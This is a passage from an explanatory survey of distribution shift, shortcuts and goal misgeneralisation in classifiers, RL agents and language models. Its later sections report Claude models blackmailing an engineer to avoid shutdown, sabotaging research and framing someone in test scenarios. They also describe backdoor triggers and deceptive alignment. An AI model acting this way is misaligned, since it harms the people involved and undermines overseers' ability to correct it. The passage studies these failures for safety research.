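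How the settings were chosen mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training gained 2.3 points when its settings were chosen using labelled data from the hidden domain. A developer with some labelled data from where the model will be used may therefore gain more by using it to choose among ordinary models than by adopting a special method.

An average across datasets can hide the fact that a method suits one of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports results for five of the datasets, on which ordinary training averaged 63.3% and IRM 61.6%. IRM scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary training on the wildlife photographs, which is within the margin of error, and 7 points lower on DomainNet. But no method in OoD-Bench beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift, which suggests that a single average is a poor test of whether remedies match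 failures.

Wiles and colleagues tested three shifts separately, in which an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the label, rare in the training data or missing from it. They trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets. Augmentation with CycleGAN was the most consistent method for spurious correlations, and pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent for rare attributes. For missing attributes, pretraining and standard augmentation ranked best overall, but on Camelyon17 the best choices were augmentation or DANN. No method was best in every case, and they concluded that one can't tell in advance from the dataset alone which method will be best.

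They also reported clear progress over ordinary training, which DomainBed did not, largely because the two studies used different baselines. Their biggest gains came from pretraining and augmentation, and DomainBed's version of ordinary training already included both on its realistic datasets. In both studies, more specialised methods added little.

### Generative classifiers

More recent work replaces the ordinary discriminative classifier with a generative one. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label with the largest p(x|y) · p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) revived this decades-old idea with modern image and text generators in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

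For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a photograph, they added noise to it and measured how well the model identified that noise when given the label "cow" and when given the label "camel". They chose the label with the smaller average error. For text, they put a class marker in front of a comment and chose the class whose marker made the comment most probable.

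A discriminative classifier that has learned to use grass can label most cows confidently. Its loss on those photographs is close to zero, so they contribute little to further learning, and the network can memorise the exceptions. A generative model must account for the whole photograph, including the horns, however well grass predicts the label. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The training signal from majority-group comments soon vanished in a discriminative model but stayed strong in a generative one.

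The generative model also learns the grass, so the weight it gives each feature matters too. Li and colleagues studied this weighting with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class. In their artificial task, a core feature varies around +1 or −1, depending on the class, with standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the core feature contributes 2/σ² to the score of a typical example, and the spurious feature contributes about 4.4.

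If σ is 0.15, the core feature contributes 89 and outweighs a misleading spurious feature. It contributes only 5.6 if σ is 0.6, and LDA then misclassifies about 37% of the examples in which the spurious feature points the wrong way. In experiments at this σ, LDA did worse than a discriminative classifier on both ID and OOD data. Generative classifiers therefore give the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within each class, which helps only if that feature is the relevant one.

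The next table compares the generative classifiers with ordinary training and with the best of three methods designed to resist shortcuts. "Shifted" means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. FMoW is the WILDS satellite dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Generative, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
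| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under shift on all five datasets, although their lead on CelebA was only half a point. On CivilComments they lost almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy. They showed effective robustness on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon17. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they did about as well under shift as their higher in-distribution accuracy would predict.

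Model size doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues gave both kinds of text classifier the same design and size, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative version and 35.7% for the discriminative one. Also training the discriminative version to predict the text, without the class marker in front, made no difference.

The result on Waterbirds may be partly due to the encoder that compressed the images for the models, which was pretrained on extra data. With a simple encoder fitted only to each dataset, accuracy on the shifted data fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, still far above the best alternative's 32.9%. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

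In the artificial task, discriminative classifiers also did better on both ID and OOD data when the irrelevant features varied little, because there was less noise to overfit. A more immediate obstacle is the computation that diffusion-based classifiers require, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. Classifying one image into two classes took 200 runs of the network.

### Worst-group results with pretrained networks

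Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers in their main comparison from scratch, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage compared with normal practice. Last-layer retraining with balanced classes scored 31.6% on Waterbirds there, but the same kind of retraining scored 89.0% in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which used a network pretrained on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the pretrained network already had useful features for recognising birds.

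Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, starts from an ordinary trained model and gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label has a low probability under the model. It then finds the few directions in the feature space along which these examples vary most, and corrects the model's scores only along those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy when developers have no group labels, even for tuning. JTT trains one model, then trains a second with the examples the first got wrong appearing more often. DPE combines several classifiers.

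| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Last-layer retraining | DPE | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% | Not given | 75.3% |

MARLA's gains are large on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert but only about 3 points on MultiNLI, where Yang and colleagues had found almost no improvement from any method. On CheXpert, it also lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%, so a developer has to weigh the worst group's gain against that loss. MARLA also can't add a feature that the original network never learned.

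EVaLS did much worse in this comparison than the results of its developers, Ghaznavi and colleagues, would suggest. It raised worst-group accuracy to 80.7% on Waterbirds but lowered it to 40.6% on MultiNLI and 38.9% on CivilComments. The version without group labels was designed for spurious correlations, and Ghaznavi and colleagues had used group labels for tuning on MultiNLI and CivilComments. The poor results may therefore come partly from applying the method to a kind of shift it was not designed for. The comparison was also run by the developers of a competing method, so it is not the fairest test.

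### When the wrong remedy does harm

Removing a shortcut is a mistake if the correlation behind it still holds in use. In the earlier example, reweighting moved the classifier from the ground rule to the shape rule. This lowers the error from 25% to 12% for a customer with 75% of animals on their usual ground, but raises it from 8% to 12% for a customer with 92%, the same share as in training.

Making domains look alike can also remove useful information. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* found that on Camelyon17, as features became more similar across hospitals, they became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue in unseen hospitals. Wiles and colleagues found DANN, a method of this kind, among the best on the same dataset, but they tuned it with labelled images from a further hospital. The remedy may help at one strength and harm at another, and a developer without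 such images can't easily tell which strengths help.

Group-robust methods can reduce accuracy when ordinary training already does well on every group. Gourabathina and colleagues tested such methods on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart conditions in which some age and sex groups are rare. An ordinary model was already 93.3% accurate on the worst group. Without group labels for tuning, JTT lowered this to 67.2%, and AFR, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples, lowered it to 52.7%. Average accuracy also fell, from 95.1% to 74.7% with JTT and 58.5% with AFR. With group labels for tuning, JTT reached 90.2% on the worst group and AFR reached 87.6%, both still below ordinary training.

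Incomplete group labels are less certain to do harm. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that for some choice of omitted group, Group DRO either has no advantage over ordinary training on the remaining groups or can leave the omitted group worse off. Their experiments gave mixed results. On CheXpert, with only patients' race labelled, Group DRO scored 69.6% on the worst combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. Last-layer retraining did worse with the same partial labels (63.9%) than with no group labels (75.8%).

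## Do the categories carry over to language models and agents?

The definitions so far assume a fixed set of labels and inputs that don't depend on what the model does. A classifier that mistakes a cow for a camel doesn't change the next photograph. An agent, however, partly determines its own inputs. For example, what a robot sees as it brings cows into a barn depends on where it drives. A language model writes text, and many different texts can answer the same question well. We have to decide what takes the place of P(X,Y) before we can apply the categories to such systems.

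### Five things that can change for an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, replaces P(X,Y) with the joint distribution of these five quantities:

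p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

Each factor can change separately. The first matters only at the start of an episode (one attempt at the task), because every later state follows from the one before.

| Component | Example for the farm robot | Nearest term for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s) at the start | The cows begin the day in another field | Covariate shift |
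| Observation mechanism, p(o\|s) | The robot gets a new camera | Domain shift |
| Policy implementation, p(a\|s,o) | The same network runs on a chip with lower precision | None, since the model itself has changed |
| Transition dynamics, p(s′\|s,a) | Mud makes the wheels slip | None, since a classifier's answers don't affect its next input |
| Reward mechanism, p(r\|s,a,s′) | The robot now earns its reward at the milking shed | Concept shift |

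Wibowo and colleagues also record whether the change happens between training and use, which they call the OOD regime, during ongoing interaction, which they call non-stationary, or both. They distinguish the source of a shift from its consequences, which include changes in the agent's routes, rewards or success rate.

This definition is narrower than "any difference in the data". As the robot learns, it visits new parts of the farm, so its data change even though the farm stays the same. If such changes counted, there would be a distribution shift every time the robot learned something useful. For the same reason, Wibowo and colleagues don't count the gap that appears when an agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's driving and then tries actions missing from the log. That gap is a lack of coverage, which can do harm even when the environment doesn't change.

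The source of a shift can be hard to identify from observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes. Later this falls to 30%, but the agent's camera now shows a mirror image. It therefore still sees "left" at the start in 70% of episodes, although two components have changed. The mirrored motion can reveal the change only once the agent moves. Wibowo and colleagues leave diagnosing unknown sources to future work.

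The classification also depends on what counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues treat a new background colour as a change in the initial state and a moving light as a change in the transitions, though both alter what the camera records. The classification of the smoking ban likewise depended on which variables the model used.

### One shift tells little about another

To compare the components, Wibowo and colleagues used three standard learning methods (DQN, A2C and PPO) to train agents to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes, they changed one component and continued training for another 150. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

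| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| The agent's view shifts by one square | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| The obstacles start to move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| The agent starts from another side | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| The sizes of rewards and penalties change | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| The network's action scores become coarser | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |

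DQN lost about 52 points when its view shifted but only 15 when the obstacles moved. PPO lost 27 points when the obstacles moved and did slightly better after its view shifted, partly because it was still improving when the change happened. On a 0-to-1 score that also accounts for recovery, DQN got 0.84 and PPO got 0.39 when the obstacles moved. No method did best under every change.

The experiment can't show which component is most dangerous in general, because it tested only one change per component, and a shifted view and a moving obstacle can't be measured on a common scale. Several differences between methods were also small compared with the variation between runs.

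Published results for a simulated robot hand show a clearer reversal. A method called PIE-G succeeded 86% of the time in training, 60% with strongly altered colours and 16% with a strongly altered camera position. For another method, SGQN, the rates were 89%, 32% and 51%. A developer who tested only colours would have chosen PIE-G, and might then have used it on a robot whose camera position was very different from the one in training, where SGQN did better. Wibowo and colleagues therefore recommend that any claim of robustness specify which components and changes were tested.

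### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The same change in environment can make an agent fail in two ways. One is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The other is goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first to demonstrate experimentally. The paper defines it as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

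The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. In the terms of Wibowo and colleagues, moving the coin is a change in the initial state, and the category is the same whether the agent runs past the coin or falls into a pit.

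Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't determine which one the agent learned. To find out what it had learned, the team made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it was heading right rather than aiming for the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

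Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn on the changed levels without reward information. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

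### Where the comparison with shortcuts stops

Running right closely resembles a shortcut. Like the location of the stars and moons, it fits the training data and passes an in-distribution test, so it belongs in the same place in the nested scheme of rules. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes for the real goal for reasons similar to those that lead models to learn shortcuts, such as the features involved being simpler. They also suggest a reason specific to reinforcement learning, that a substitute may provide more frequent feedback than the real goal. They trained one agent to open chests in a maze with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

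An agent's behaviour can show that it has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, as when it avoids every obstacle but misses the coin. When a classifier labels a camel on grass "cow", it is hard to say how much of the error is lost skill and how much is a wrong goal. Unlike a classifier, an agent also chooses its next situation, so one that competently pursues the wrong objective can reach much worse states than an incompetent one would reach by accident.

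Goals are also harder to establish than features. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing a goal and for a mechanical rule without one. On a small grid, where every square was a possible goal, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a misgeneralising path was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path from a capability failure. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In CoinRun, "run to the right" is therefore a hypothesis that fits the behaviour and is supported by the wall experiment. It is not quite complete, because the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

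The definition of goal misgeneralisation also depends on both a learned rule and an outcome. An agent that always runs to the right has learned the wrong rule, but it is not misgeneralising as long as the coin stays on the right. By contrast, a classifier that relies on grass has a shortcut before it makes any mistakes, unless shortcuts are defined circularly, as requiring failure on OOD data. That circular definition is closer to the definition of goal misgeneralisation.

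Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores highly while doing something the developer didn't want. The CoinRun agent had the right reward function but scored poorly on it.

### What counts as a shift for a language model

A language model's input is a prompt. Tamang and colleagues describe unfamiliar vocabulary or styles as covariate shift, and a change in the required mapping from prompt to answer as concept shift. Zhao adds changes in tools, laws, goals and the model or person that judges the answers. If a judge starts to prefer short answers, for example, the score falls even though the prompts and the model's answers stay the same. Zhao therefore treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, much as Wibowo and colleagues include the reward. The model's outputs can also change its future inputs,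 because users adapt their prompts to what it writes.

It is hard to show that any of these inputs is new to a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding errors to the test stories. The researchers set the size of the shift by choosing the share of misspelt words. With similar control over training data, researchers can tell whether a language model fails because it uses a shortcut or because its data left something out.

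### Shortcuts and missing coverage in controlled training data

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to apply a series of functions to six-letter strings. One function keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. They then tested the models on combinations of these functions that were not in the training data.

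Some new combinations can give the same output as ones the model has already seen. For "banana", keeping the vowels and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. A model that has memorised the overall effect of one order can therefore answer for the other without applying the functions step by step. Pruthi and colleagues counted two combinations as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of strings, and grouped combinations linked by a chain of such matches into one class.

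They split the combinations into training and test sets with different amounts of overlap between classes. "Direct" models, trained only on final outputs, scored 70% when every test combination had an equivalent in training and 4% when none had. No two combinations of the six random letter substitutions were equivalent, and direct models scored 0% on new ones. Models also trained on the intermediate results scored almost 100%.

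To study coverage separately, they varied how often each function appeared in each position. Their main measure is the average over positions of

Σ q(t) · ln( q(t) / p(t) )

where p(t) and q(t) are the shares of function t in that position in training and in testing. Suppose two functions are equally common in some position in the test. The sum for that position is 0.51 if training had them in a ratio of 90 to 10, and 1.61 for 99 to 1. It is infinite if one of them never appeared there, which is the familiar case of an input outside the training support. As the measure rose, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, including those trained on intermediate steps.

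So a model can fail from poor coverage even when it has learned to work step by step. But the two causes are not fully independent. Accuracy fell faster in the dataset with equivalent combinations, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that uneven coverage can create a spurious correlation between a function and its position.

The effect of equivalent combinations also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When the team fine-tuned it to predict the output of computer programs, accuracy improved substantially if the training data contained other programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Real programs differ in many ways, so the team doesn't claim that equivalence is the only reason for the difference.

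In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a shortcut into the data they used to fine-tune OLMo-2, an open language model. The data consisted of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, and each kind of fact always appeared in its own sentence structure (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). They then tested the model with some facts written in the structure of another kind. The table shows how often the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave the expected answer.

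| Wording of the test prompt | Usual structure | Structure from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

A high score on antonyms is a bad sign, because the model gives the original answer even though the sentence now means something else. The low score on random words shows that structure alone wasn't enough. Larger models were no less affected. With the training wording, the drop was 51 points for the 1-billion-parameter version, 41 for the 7-billion and 54 for the 13-billion.

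I would not attribute the whole drop to a shortcut. To avoid giving hints, Shaib and colleagues wrote sentences that state that two things are related without saying how, so in training the sentence structure helped show which relation was meant. When the structure changed, it was no longer clear whether the answer should be a country or something else, and a careful human reader might also have been unsure. On existing data about the sentiment of messages, where the task is clearer, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 still fell from 85% to 48% when synonym prompts used another domain's template. Llama-4-Maverick's results were less regular. It scored 33% in both cases with synonyms but fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms.

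### Does alignment training generalise?

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend in situations they can't list in advance. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 model sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They also ran a broader automated audit of its behaviour in other situations.

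| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate audit. The model that did best in the audit was trained on conversations much less like the tests, in which the user had to make the difficult choice and the assistant only gave advice.

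The advice data may have worked better because its answers were better, rather than because it was further from the tests. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had rewritten the advice to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. The advice data and the test-like scenarios therefore differed in both answer quality and subject, and the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

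Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model use tools on its own. This is a diversity shift, in which a feature of the new situation is missing from training. In support of this explanation, adding tool descriptions to chat exercises helped even though the exercises didn't require the tools. Training on stories and documents about well-behaved AI systems, which also didn't resemble the tests, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

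The narrow success of the test-like training looks more like a shortcut. A model could learn to recognise the typical plot, with a strong goal and a tempting secret in someone's email, and behave well whenever it appears, which would lower the test score without changing what the model does elsewhere. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a model that had learned a sound rule for a small range of situations. Telling these apart would require editing the plot while keeping the ethical choice the same. Kutasov and colleagues made one such edit when testing the original model, giving the AI in the sabotage scenario a name other than Claude. The model then chose sabotage much more often, so its good behaviour depended partly on an irrelevant name.

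Training on cases that resemble the test also makes the test a less reliable measure, just as tuning a classifier against a familiar test set does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues add that even a score of zero for Opus 4.5 doesn't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't cover.

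Models trained on the same examples of good behaviour can still end up with different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found this when they first trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them all the same alignment training. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in copies of BERT, except that here the earlier documents, rather than chance, determine which rule the model adopts.

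### Matching shifts to safety problems

In their survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) link each kind of shift to a safety problem by comparing formal definitions. They suggest that researchers could apply methods from one field to the other wherever the definitions match. The table shows four of the links.

| Kind of shift | Safety problem | Reason for the link |
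|---|---|---|
| Groups change in proportion | Unequal error rates between groups | Training neglects small groups |
| A spurious correlation changes | Backdoor attacks | An attacker plants the correlation |
| A spurious correlation changes | Failures of inner alignment | The model pursues something that only went with the training objective |
| New classes appear | Overconfident answers | The model should signal that it is unsure |

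The link to backdoors is one of the closest. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training photographs and labels them all "cow". The sticker then predicts "cow" perfectly in the poisoned data but has no connection to cows elsewhere. This fits the definition of a spurious correlation exactly, although an attacker created it deliberately rather than a photographer introducing it through carelessness.

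The link to inner alignment is looser. Inner alignment means that the objective a system has learned matches the objective it was trained on. Liu and colleagues treat a classifier's use of the background as a learned objective that differs from the intended one. But the term comes from work on models that search internally for ways to reach a goal, and a classifier can respond to grass without doing so. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from inner alignment failure because goal misgeneralisation can occur without this kind of search.

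Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents and language models don't fit their definitions perfectly. The fit is worst for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being modified and then stops once it is in use. Such a model would fail because it can tell that the situation has changed, whereas a classifier that relies on grass fails because it can't tell.

The proposal to transfer methods also has a practical limit. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the methods they discuss, compares training environments in which the spurious correlation differs. The original CoinRun levels didn't allow this comparison because the coin was always on the right. Once Langosco and colleagues added levels where the coin was elsewhere, ordinary training was enough to remove most of the problem.
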